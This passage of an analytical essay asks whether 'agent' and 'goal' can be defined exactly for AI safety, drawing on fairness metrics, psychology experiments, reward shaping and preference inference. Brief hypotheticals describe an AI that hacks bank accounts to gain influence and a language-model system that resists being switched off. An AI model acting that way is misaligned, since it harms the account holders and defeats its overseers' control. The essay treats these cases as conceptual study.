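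Taken literally, two of these requirements conflict. Suppose programmers hand-write a planning program with an explicit goal. The program could acquire money and resist being switched off, so under one requirement it must count as goal-directed. But the arguments about learned goals don't apply to it, because its goal did not arise in training, so under the other requirement it must not count. Shimi presumably has only trained systems in mind, which removes the conflict. Someone who started from the word "goal", without asking what the definition was for, could easily miss that restriction.

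Wentworth, who hopes to find True Names, pushed Shimi to start from applications. His plan is to define a concept for one use at a time and then unify the results into a single definition. He generally wants at least three uses, as different from one another as possible, and compares the process to locating a point on a map by triangulation. The comparison assumes that there is a single point to locate, which Wyeth doubts.

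Shimi also warns people who, like him, trained in mathematics or theoretical computer science against two mistakes. One is to rush from a vague idea to an ad hoc formula, then study the formula without checking whether it fits the idea. He made this mistake himself with a definition of goal-directedness, as Wentworth pointed out. The other is to judge a definition by how sophisticated, elegant or general its mathematics is. In his experience, basic tools such as graphs and probability distributions are usually enough, and an elegant definition that loses a crucial detail is incomplete. He gives philosophers and most social scientists the opposite advice, because they may formalize too little.

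Researchers can check whether a definition made for one use does its job, which gives some protection against ad hoc formulas. But it doesn't protect against the possibility that people will later need one answer and find that their definitions give several.

### Two kinds of convergence

Mathematicians have split at least one concept, the convergence of functions, with hardly any loss. Cauchy's proof about sums of continuous functions failed because "converges" can mean two things. The functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 to 1, converge in one sense but not the other.

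At x = 0.5, the values of xⁿ are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and they approach 0 as n grows. The same happens at every x below 1, though more slowly when x is close to 1. At x = 1, every value is 1. Since the values approach a limit at each point, mathematicians say that the functions converge pointwise. Every xⁿ is continuous, but the limit function is not, because it equals 0 everywhere below 1 and then jumps to 1.

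Uniform convergence is stricter. For any margin of error, there must be a single n from which the functions stay within that margin of their limit at every x. Let the margin be 0.1. At x = 0.5, xⁿ is below 0.1 from n = 4 onwards, at x = 0.9 from n = 22, and at x = 0.99 from n = 230. No n is large enough for every x, because for any n there is some x below 1 at which xⁿ is still 0.5. The functions therefore converge pointwise but not uniformly.

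Cauchy's claim is true for uniform convergence but false for pointwise convergence. Uniform convergence is sufficient for a continuous limit, but not necessary. If we leave out the point x = 1, the limit is 0 everywhere and therefore continuous, but the convergence is still not uniform.

This split caused little trouble because mathematicians could work out how the two concepts are related, and none of their problems depended on whether xⁿ "really" converges. Uniform convergence always implies pointwise convergence, and for any theorem they can ask which of the two it needs.

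The two concepts also coincide when there are only finitely many values of x, because the largest n needed for any one value works for all of them. Similarly, several theories of bounded agents might all turn into expected utility theory when the limits on time and memory are removed, yet disagree about every agent that has limits. Researchers then couldn't use the agreement in the ideal case to choose between the theories.

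### Definitions of fairness that conflict

The split in the concept of fairness was more painful. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled black people as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The company that made the program replied that the label was about equally accurate for both groups, since similar shares of the black and white defendants labelled higher-risk went on to reoffend. Each side relied on a different definition of fairness, and both definitions were exact and reasonable.

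The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova then showed why a program usually cannot satisfy both. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. The precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who do not reoffend. These quantities always satisfy

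false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

Suppose the program has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the program flags 400 of them. Those 400 must be 80% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in all, 100 of them wrongly. That is 20% of the 500 who do not reoffend. In the second group the base rate is 20%, so 200 people reoffend and the program flags 160 of them. It flags 200 people in all, 40 of them wrongly, which is 5% of the 800 who do not reoffend. A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

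If precision and miss rates stay equal between the groups, better programming cannot remove this difference unless the base rates are also equal or the program never flags anyone wrongly. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 5% while keeping its precision at 0.8, the program would have to miss 400 of the group's 500 reoffenders.

Chouldechova's result was progress, because people could no longer demand every kind of equality and blame the programmers for failing to deliver it. But the people in this dispute wanted to know whether the program was fair, and the definitions did not settle which kind of fairness to give up. A mathematician can use uniform convergence in one proof and pointwise convergence in the next, whereas a court that adopts a program has to accept its precision, misses and false positives together.

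### Which pattern would agency follow?

Many disagreements between definitions of agency look as harmless as the difference between the two kinds of convergence. A chess program is an agent on Dennett's view but probably not on an account based on self-maintenance. A programmer and a biologist can each use the definition that suits their work, although nobody has explained how these definitions are related as precisely as mathematicians did for the two kinds of convergence.

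Partial definitions seem more likely to conflict when they have to guide a decision. *Meta-theory of rationality*, a series of essays by Wyeth, is about how closely a theory for building agents should be connected with theories for describing them or for becoming a better one. According to the title of one essay, a theory of actions is not the same as a theory of policies. In a standard puzzle in decision theory, a traveller is stranded in a desert, and a driver offers to take him to town for $100, payable on arrival. She is very good at reading people and will take him only if she expects him to pay. Once he is in town, keeping the money is the better action, but someone whose policy is to keep the money is unlikely to get the lift. "Rational" can have one exact meaning for actions and another for policies, but the two definitions would conflict on whether the traveller should pay, and he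 can't follow both.

A developer who is deciding whether to release an AI system is in a similar position. If the system has a dangerous goal on one definition but not on another, the developer still has to release it or hold it back. A cautious developer could hold back any system that fails on any definition. Suppose there are three tests, based on three definitions, and each catches 80% of dangerous systems but also flags 10% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, the three together catch

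1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

of dangerous systems, and wrongly flag 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of harmless ones. But if all three miss the same dangerous systems, they catch no more than one test would. Wentworth's advice to choose very different uses would help here, though an unfamiliar kind of AI system might escape every test for the same reason.

Partial definitions are least helpful to someone who wants a guarantee about all agents. Proofs based on three definitions cover only the systems that satisfy at least one of them, so researchers would also need an argument that every agent does. Turing's analysis gave logicians a similar reason to think that their definitions covered every method of calculation. Anyone who had such an argument for agents would already be close to a single definition, because "satisfies at least one of these three" is itself an exact condition. That condition might be clumsy and have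 few theorems of its own, but it would cover the right systems.

Wyeth argues instead that AI safety may not need a guarantee about all agents. He thinks researchers want something closer to "deconfusion about a specific agent". Designing something that works predictably is often easier than checking an arbitrary thing someone else made. For example, Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0, but anyone can build a machine that has no instruction to print one. A commenter wanted to design agents as nuclear engineers design power plants, knowing the energy output and the radiation in advance. Those engineers need exact concepts of energy and radiation, but not an exact definition of "power plant".

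Wyeth suggests that researchers who want to understand trust between people and AI systems should study trust directly rather than what a mind is. Another commenter doubts that this would work for a system that can change itself. Designers would have to know which of its features will last, which the commenter thinks they could hardly learn without understanding minds in general. By analogy with life, researchers might first need to know enough to build simple working versions of a cell's parts.

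Even if Wyeth is right, his approach helps only with systems designed to be predictable. A government that wanted the same assurance about every AI system on the market would also have to deal with systems not designed for such a proof.

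## Whether people agree on what counts as an agent

The three views imply different patterns of agreement about what counts as an agent. If agency is like computability, people should agree on most cases before anyone defines it. If applying the word depends on interpretation, their judgments should vary with their standards. If the word needs several definitions, their judgments should vary with their purposes. It therefore makes sense to test the condition of stable examples first.

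### Clear cases and a bottle cap

Nearly everyone would call a person an agent, and also a dog hunting a rabbit. When the rabbit turns, the dog turns too, and when a fence blocks the way, the dog looks for a gap. Nearly everyone would deny that a stone is an agent, even one that always rolls to the bottom of a hill.

A clear non-case can refute a definition. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan used one against a common definition of "optimiser". He wanted developers to be able to tell from a program's code, before running it, whether it was optimising something. By the definition he criticised, a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system did not exist or did something random. Water in a bottle would evaporate or spill without the cap, so by this definition the cap is optimising the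 amount of water in the bottle. Filan thinks this is plainly wrong, because the cap is only a rigid object and the optimiser was whoever designed it to keep the water in.

One could reply that a real optimiser must be easier to describe by its aim than by its mechanism, which is not true of a cap. Filan's second example, his liver, avoids this reply because the liver is extremely complicated. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, so his bank balance is much higher because of it, but it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

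In the discussion that followed, commenters tried to repair the definition, and none of them defended counting the cap as an optimiser. One suggested that an optimiser should succeed in a wide range of circumstances, even when something is working against it. An ordinary cap stays on until someone unscrews it, whereas an imaginary superintelligent cap would find ways to stop them. Another commenter required a system to sense some part of the world, to have at least two possible responses, and to connect the two in a way that tends to raise the quantity being optimised. This requirement excludes the cap, which senses nothing, but whether it includes a bubble rising through boiling water depends on whether the bubble has the "option" of going another way. Filan later wrote that he knew of no definition that avoided his counterexamples.

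The examples work only because people already agree about bottle caps and bank balances, just as logicians already agreed that Ackermann's function was calculable. Agency has one advantage that computability lacked, since anyone can name things that clearly aren't agents.

Filan's subject was optimisers, which may not be the same as agents. He counts gradient ascent, a procedure that repeatedly takes a small step uphill, as an optimiser, and few people would call it an agent. The cap still works as a counterexample to a definition of "agent", since it is neither an agent nor an optimiser. People do not agree on whether the liver is an optimiser, though they agree that it is not optimising a bank balance. One commenter would call it a health optimiser, and added that a medical scientist might prefer to list what it does to the blood.

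### Thermostats, bacteria, companies and language models

In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton prefer not to look for a single definition of "agent". They list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing its surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva has only the beginnings of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. They see little reason to deny that it is an agent of a limited kind, and they think the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A grain of sand is not an agent, even if the current carries it along a path like the larva's.

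Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, set a stricter test. They argue that an agent must act on beliefs and desires, choose actions that follow rationally from them, and be explainable in these terms, and that autonomy and goal-directedness are not enough. But they interpret "belief" and "desire" broadly. A belief can be a set of probabilities for possible states of the world, and a desire can be a preference for some observations over others. A simple simulated creature looking for cheese in a T-shaped maze can therefore pass. A sponge larva would pass only if something inside it played these two roles, and it is far from obvious that anything does.

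Thermostats fall near the boundary on most accounts, including that of Orseau and colleagues. Chai and Railton think a motion-sensitive light switch, a similar device, has little agency because it can only make fixed responses.

If agency comes from self-maintenance, a bacterium has a better claim to being an agent than a thermostat does, because it swims towards sugar and keeps itself alive. A commenter on Filan's essay disagrees, noting that bubbles in boiling water also appear, move, grow, divide and vanish. The commenter thinks a bacterium seems more like an agent than a bubble does only because we know less about how a bacterium works. Someone replied that this cannot be the whole explanation, since a programmer can understand an algorithm completely and still see that it is optimising.

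Chai and Railton think an organised group, such as a company, can itself be an agent as well as being made up of agents. Wyeth was less definite about whether the United Kingdom is one. To meet the stricter test, a company would need beliefs and desires of its own, not just those of its staff. Dennett's view conflicts with accounts based on self-maintenance over chess programs. Chai and Railton side with Dennett and call the game-playing program AlphaZero an artificial agent.

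People disagree about whether language models are agents partly because they have different systems in mind. Chai and Railton say that image-recognition programs are not usually considered agents, because they only predict and categorise. A language model on its own also does little more than predict text. But developers can build a system around it that plans, runs programs and works on a task over many steps, and Chai and Railton call such systems AI agents.

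Some disagreement remains even after the system is specified. Altair did not think the AI models of 2025 displayed the phenomenon he was studying. Wilson and colleagues require that an observer be able to trace an action back to the beliefs and desires that caused it. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a large language model, so even a very capable one would seem to fail their test. On this test, a system becomes a better candidate for agency as people learn to explain it. The commenter who compared bacteria with bubbles thought the opposite, that things stop seeming like agents once we understand them.

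### Triangles that chase each other

The obvious experiment would be to give people a list of these cases, without a definition, and ask which are agents. In the best-known experiments in this area, researchers asked other questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether people agree on what counts as an agent.

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a stop-motion film of cardboard shapes, about two and a half minutes long. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door.

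In the first experiment, they asked 34 women to write down what happened in the film. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a woman, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

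In the second experiment, Heider and Simmel told 36 women to interpret the shapes as people and then asked them questions. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the house because it was afraid or wanted to avoid the fight. These answers show how closely people agree once they interpret the shapes as people, but not whether they would do so without being told to.

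A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. One was about a prisoner escaping from his executioner, and another about parents arguing over a child. So agreement on the plot depended heavily on the order of events.

According to *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019), viewers of Heider and Simmel's original film "almost inevitably" interpreted the shapes as rational agents. They described the shapes this way, but presumably none of them believed that a cardboard triangle wanted anything, and most would probably have said no if asked whether it was really an agent. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to the same cues when they see movement as purposeful, and that the intentional stance comes easily to them. It also shows why a definition of "agent" should match people's considered judgements rather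 than their first impressions.

The tendency also seems to grow during childhood. In *Children's Perception of Animacy*, a study of children aged five to nine, the nine-year-olds used more animate phrases to describe moving shapes than the five-year-olds did. Older children may see more purposes in the movements, or they may just be better at telling stories.

### The chairman and the environment

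Many definitions of "agent" mention goals or intentions, so it also matters how people use those words. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits. In one she adds that it will harm the environment, and in the other that it will help the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and has the predicted effect.

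Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of the others said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe got a similar result from 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to capture a hill and does not care what happens to them. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 30% said he had done so intentionally. On a scale from 0 to 6, blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4 across the two experiments.

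Later researchers have mostly confirmed the effect. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records two from 2018, both successful. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) put the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even larger difference, with 90.5% saying the harm was intentional and 7.5% saying the help was.

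At least one study, Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, did not find the effect. Rasouli Manesh gave sixteen stories to 416 Iranian students, 26 per story. If the effect had been as strong as in Knobe's first experiment, about 21 of 26 students would have called a harmful side effect intentional, and about 6 of 26 a helpful one. A difference that large would have been hard to miss, even in groups this small. The effect is well established in the chairman story, but it may depend on the story or on who reads it.

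The chairman is clearly an agent in both stories, so the results don't bear on which things are agents. They also don't show that people disagree about what is intentional, since about nine in ten of the Germans agreed with one another about each story. But it is difficult to define exactly what they are agreeing about. The chairman could be represented by a utility function equal to the company's profit. That function is the same in both stories, and so is his policy of approving whatever raises profit. A definition of "intentional" that mentioned only these would have to treat the harm and the help alike, but most people treat them differently.

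Knobe thinks the concept of intentional action is partly normative. Others think people infer more about the chairman's attitude from the harm story. For example, someone who goes ahead after a warning of harm may seem to have accepted the harm as a tradeoff, whereas a benefit requires no tradeoff. Researchers also disagree about whether these judgments are mistaken. Someone who wants an exact concept of a goal could depart from ordinary usage here, as physicists did when they trusted thermometers over how warm things felt. The chairman's goal is profit in both stories, and a definition with that result would lose little that alignment researchers need. But they would then have to count indifference to harm as a separate danger, since an AI system could do terrible damage that was never its goal.

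### Who caused the theft?

In more recent experiments, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), people in Britain and the United States read about an AI system that takes money by hacking bank accounts. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far the user and the AI had each caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

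In one experiment with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided for itself. Some participants read that a user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. Others read that the user only told the AI to make money, and the AI chose the method. In a third version, the AI also chose the goal, because it had worked out that money would give it more influence. The average ratings for causing the losses were as follows.

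| What the AI decided | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor method | 82 | 62 |
| The method only | 51 | 80 |
| Both goal and method | 48 | 78 |

Choosing the method made a large difference to the ratings, but choosing the goal as well made no significant further difference. This is slightly surprising if people think of an agent as something with goals of its own. But the AI carried out the theft in all three versions, and the ratings may already have been too high to rise much.

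Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts. The person received a rating of over 90, higher than the AI had received for the same decision. The AI that gave the instruction received less than 30, whereas a human user who gave the same instruction had received 51. So when people assign causal responsibility, they consider who decided what, but they also seem to treat a human's decision as more of a cause than an AI's.

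Carro and Lagnado also told new participants that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the theft, and a separate tool, which carried it out. The user's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done exactly the same thing. The language model received 69 and the tool 78, even though the tool was following the model's directions. Ordinary judgements about responsibility therefore seem to fail the test that Goodman's "grue" suggested, since they change with how the system is described.

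These experiments measured responsibility, not whether people considered the AI an agent. Carro and Lagnado decided in advance which versions had more "agency", by which they meant autonomy. They took their definition of an agent from other researchers, and it requires goal-directed action in several domains, so it would exclude a chess program. People can also blame something without having a view on whether it is an agent, or accept that it is an agent without blaming it, as they do with a dog that steals food. The results do show that people care whether a system chose its own means, which a definition of "agent" might mention.

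### Which solids are polyhedra?

An example from the history of mathematics suggests that disputed cases don't rule out an exact concept. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, presents the history of Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, as a discussion between a teacher and pupils. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and for a pyramid with a square base, 5 − 8 + 5 = 2.

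The teacher offers a proof by imagining that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber, cutting out one face, and stretching the rest flat on the blackboard. Stretching doesn't change the number of corners or edges, so one can count them on the flat network. But some solids do not obey the formula. A picture frame made of four bars with slanting joints has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Two triangular pyramids that touch at a single point give 7 − 12 + 8 = 3.

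One response is to deny that these are polyhedra, which Lakatos calls "monster-barring". *Euler's theorem under the microscope* shows how one can exclude the two pyramids by requiring a route between any two faces that never crosses an edge at a corner. It also discusses a star-shaped solid that one can describe in two ways. If its faces are twelve five-pointed stars that pass through one another, then 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. But if only the triangles visible from outside count as faces, then 32 − 90 + 60 = 2, and the formula holds.

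The pupils eventually call a polyhedron "Eulerian" if it obeys the formula. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) explains that this distinction proved worth making because it picks out the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere without tearing or gluing. A picture frame is not one of them because it has a hole. Mathematicians later found that each such hole lowers the total by 2, which is why the frame gives 0. Nobody now has to decide whether a frame is "really" a polyhedron. Lakatos's dialogue tidies up events and leaves much of the real history to its footnotes, but it shows how people can disagree about cases and still end up with exact concepts.

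### How marginal are the disputed cases?

Lakatos's example is enough to answer the disputes about thermostats and bacteria. A definition of "agent" could include or exclude them with little loss, much as a definition of "polyhedron" could include or exclude two pyramids that touch at a point. The disputes about companies and chess programs matter more to some people, but a lawyer and a biologist can settle them differently without causing problems for each other.

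Language models are marginal in the sense that they are far from the typical examples of agents. But they are also among the systems for which people most want a definition, and one that settled their status arbitrarily would be of little use to anyone worried about them. Monster-barring would be especially tempting here. Suppose someone proves that every agent of a certain kind lets people switch it off, and a system built on a language model then resists being switched off. Declaring that the system is not an agent would save the theorem but would not make anyone safer.

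The disagreement also covers more than it did for polyhedra. Everyone could count the corners of the picture frame, so the pupils disagreed only about what to call it and what to do with the formula. People who disagree about whether a language model is an agent often disagree about the facts as well, such as whether anything inside it represents a goal. Researchers might settle some of these factual questions and still disagree about whether to call it an agent.

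Researchers could instead begin with people, dogs and bottle caps, find a definition that fits them, and accept whatever it implies about language models. Logicians did something like this with Turing's definition, but they had good reason to trust it, and its serious rivals gave the same results. Chai and Railton's list and the stricter test of Wilson and colleagues both include people and exclude stones, but they seem to give different results for a system built on a language model. People don't yet agree about agents well enough to choose between two reasonable definitions, although they agree well enough to reject a bad one.

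## Whether behaviour can settle what a system's goal is

People who agree that a dog is an agent can still disagree about what its goal is. A dog that runs to the door when its owner picks up the keys may want a walk, or it may want company. For "goal" to have an extensional target, these questions would need settled answers that a definition could match. Behaviour is often the only evidence available, so it would often have to be enough to settle such questions. Computer science has one concept that behaviour settles completely and a closely related one that it does not.

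### Functions and algorithms

Two programs compute the same function if they give the same output for every input, however differently they work. This criterion gave definitions of computability something definite to match.

It is much harder to say when two programs use the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore asked for a definition, and listed this among problems that were "probably pie-in-the-sky". He wanted it to allow that programs in different languages can use the same algorithm, and that programs computing the same function can use different ones. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no exact definition can do this. Dershowitz and Gurevich also proposed axioms for what algorithms can compute, so they do not oppose exact definitions in general.

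One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. Dividing 48 by 18 and continuing with the remainders gives 12, 6 and 0, as before. Euclid subtracted the smaller number from the larger until the two were equal, which gives 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, 12 and 6, and 6 and 6. A third version replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number. Since 48 is only 6 away from 54, which is 3 × 18, this version gets to 6 in one step, without producing 12. Mathematicians call all three Euclid's algorithm, but a teacher whose pupils can subtract and cannot yet divide has a good reason to treat the first two as different.

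Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on what someone wants the algorithm for. Two programs might differ only in how much memory they need, which matters mainly on small devices. Blass and colleagues conclude that any useful notion of "the same algorithm" will suit some purposes and not others.

Some difficulties remain even when the purpose is fixed. Blass sorts his students' exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by eye, and then merging the stacks in pairs. With 64 papers he would make 16 stacks of four. Slightly larger stacks would hardly make it a new method. But if every stack had one paper, he would only be merging, and if there were one stack of 64, he would sort it all by eye and merge nothing. Textbooks treat these extremes as two different algorithms, mergesort and insertion sort. If each small change leaves the algorithm the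 same, the extremes must be the same algorithm too, which few people would accept.

People are still working on the problem. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) proposes that two programs express the same algorithm if they have the same execution traces, which are records of the steps a program takes. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which has the same main title as Blass's paper, uses a metric, or measure of distance. A metric could handle the exam papers, because many small distances can add up to a large one, but someone would still have to decide how close two algorithms must be to count as the same.

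If a system's goal depends only on what it would do in every situation, goals are like functions, and a definition has something definite to match. If two systems could behave identically but have different goals, goals are more like algorithms, and a definition would have to say which internal differences count as differences in goal.

### Different rewards, the same best plan

Many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which plan is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a less obvious change to the rewards that also leaves the best plan the same.

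Suppose a system values a reward less the longer it has to wait for it. Its discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. For every move from a state s to a state s′, add to the reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The best policies stay the same, whatever Φ is.

For example, let γ be 0.9. From state A, a system can stay there for a reward of 0 or enter state B for a reward of 1. Once in B, it stays there for ever and receives no further reward. Let Φ(A) be 5 and Φ(B) be 0. The reward for staying in A becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and the reward for entering B becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4.

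With the new numbers, the penalty for entering B is eight times the penalty for staying. But the system incurs the entry penalty only once and the staying penalty at every step, so the larger entry penalty alone doesn't mean the system should avoid B. The discounted totals for four plans are as follows.

| Plan | Original rewards | New rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Enter B at once | 1 | −4 |
| Wait one step, then enter | 0.9 | −4.1 |
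| Wait two steps, then enter | 0.81 | −4.19 |
| Never enter | 0 | −5 |

Every total has fallen by exactly 5, so entering B at once is still best. When the system arrives in a state, it gains γ times that state's Φ. When it leaves one step later, it loses Φ, discounted by a further factor of γ, so the two terms cancel. Only −Φ for the starting state remains, and it is the same for every plan. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other added terms are guaranteed to leave the best plan unchanged unless one assumes more about the environment.

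This ambiguity looks harmless. People can measure hills from sea level or from the valley floor and still agree about which is highest. One could say that all these reward functions represent the same goal.

But whether the two reward functions lead to the same behaviour depends on how patient the system is. If the discount factor is lowered to 0.5, then with the new rewards of −0.5 and −4, entering B at once still gives −4, but staying in A for ever gives only −0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = −1, so the system should never enter B. With the original rewards, it should still enter immediately. Two reward functions that were interchangeable for a patient system therefore make opposite behaviour optimal for an impatient one. As with algorithms, people have to know what they will use the goal for before they can say whether two versions of it are the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability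 in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which changes to a reward function affect which of the things researchers calculate from it.

A difference in rewards can also produce the same behaviour as a difference in expectations. Many learning systems estimate how well each action will turn out and correct the estimates as they learn. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives the extra terms with one that receives the original rewards but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ. In the example, the first learner starts with an estimate of 0 for entering B and gets −4, while the second starts with an estimate of 5 and gets 1. Both get 4 less than they estimated, so they make the same correction. Wiewiora proves that the corrections match throughout learning and that, for a broad class of policies, nobody could tell the two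 learners apart by watching them.

### A mouse that hates cheese

So far the assumption has been that the system always chooses the best plan for its reward function. People and animals often don't, so anyone who infers their goals from their behaviour has to allow for mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much harder this makes the inference. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases.

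Suppose a mouse turns towards the cheese wherever someone puts it. Perhaps it likes cheese and chooses the best action. It would behave the same way if it hated cheese and always chose the worst action by its own standards. Or it might have no preferences, and a planner that sends it towards cheese whatever its reward function is. Moving the cheese helped to distinguish the mouse from a wind-up toy, but it can't show which of these accounts is true, because the mouse would follow the cheese under all three.

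For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour rules out no reward function. A machine that tried to help someone by working out what she wanted could therefore do a great deal of damage, because whatever it did, she might have a reward function on which it fell short by at least half of the largest possible amount.

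Armstrong and Mindermann devote most of their paper to answering the natural objection that the cheese-hating mouse is absurdly complicated, so a preference for hypotheses with short programs would rule it out.

Suppose the mouse's complete policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. Any planner and reward function that together produce the policy must take at least nearly as many, because running the planner on the reward function recovers the policy. Describing the mouse as having no preferences takes hardly more than 1,000 bits, since the planner is just the policy and the reward function is always 0. Another description of about the same length treats the mouse as never making a mistake. Its planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 for the action the policy specifies and 0 for any other.

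The description of the mouse as a cheese-hater is also short. Reversing the sign of every reward in any sensible account of the mouse, and having the planner reverse the signs again before using them, adds a few bits at most. If it adds ten, a rule that halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit would favour the cheese-lover by about a thousand to one. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and in some other language the cheese-hater might have the shorter description. The rule would then favour the cheese-hater, and no observation of the mouse could correct the mistake.

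By contrast, a realistic account of a person is long, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people wanted would have to separate how much they valued each item from the effect of the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore think that a preference for simplicity would favour the silly accounts over the realistic one. They give several arguments for this but call it a conjecture, whereas they prove the results about the short descriptions, given a reasonable programming language.

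Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. If one also counts the time a program takes to run, the mouse with no preferences does well because its planner only has to follow the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude these cases, but one can construct others that spread the complexity more evenly.

Yet people judge one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which is close to Davidson's view that we must ascribe beliefs and desires together by such a standard. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. They also cite evidence that the assumptions vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People asked about a well-known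 puzzle in decision theory disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

Accounts that predict the same behaviour now can differ about what the mouse would do if a breeder made it better at planning. A cheese-lover would reach the cheese faster, while a cheese-hater that no longer planned perversely would run away from it. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what the mouse will do next. But AI developers are in the breeder's position because they regularly make new systems more capable than the old ones. They want to know which tendencies will grow stronger, and a list of everything the present system does doesn't help them predict that.

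### More mazes, and a look inside

More observation can remove some of the uncertainty about a system's goal. If the cheese is in a warm corridor, a mouse that goes there might want food or heat. One can move the cheese to a cold corridor and see where the mouse goes, then vary the distances to find out how far it will walk for food and for heat. In 2016 the computer scientists Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh separated the ambiguities that such tests can remove from those they cannot. If a system always behaves optimally, watching it in every possible kind of environment leaves only trivial ambiguities about its rewards, such as whether they are all twice as large. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* likewise explains why behaviour from several tasks leaves fewer possible reward functions than behaviour from a single task.

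These tests work only if the observer already knows how well the system plans. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the system's complete policy, so further observation would add nothing. The hypothesis that the system hates cheese but plans badly still fits its behaviour in every maze. In practice, researchers also can't test every environment, especially the dangerous ones that worried Rohin Shah.

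Another option is to look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing the last round of a hand of poker against Bob. Only one unlikely combination of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting as if he has it. Alice stays in. She might want the money, or she might be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same action if she also judges her chances differently. She would stay in for the money if her cards convinced her that she would probably win, and she would stay in to flatter Bob if his confidence convinced her that she would probably lose.

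Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head would see which goal she has, even when a particular action doesn't reveal it. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below one half.

But this example relies heavily on its labels. The programs contain a quantity called something like "chance of winning", and readers assume it represents that. In a brain or a trained neural network, nobody has labelled the parts, so investigators first have to find out what each part represents. They could do this by checking what makes it change and what it affects, but that brings back some of the same questions about what makes sense of the system as a whole.

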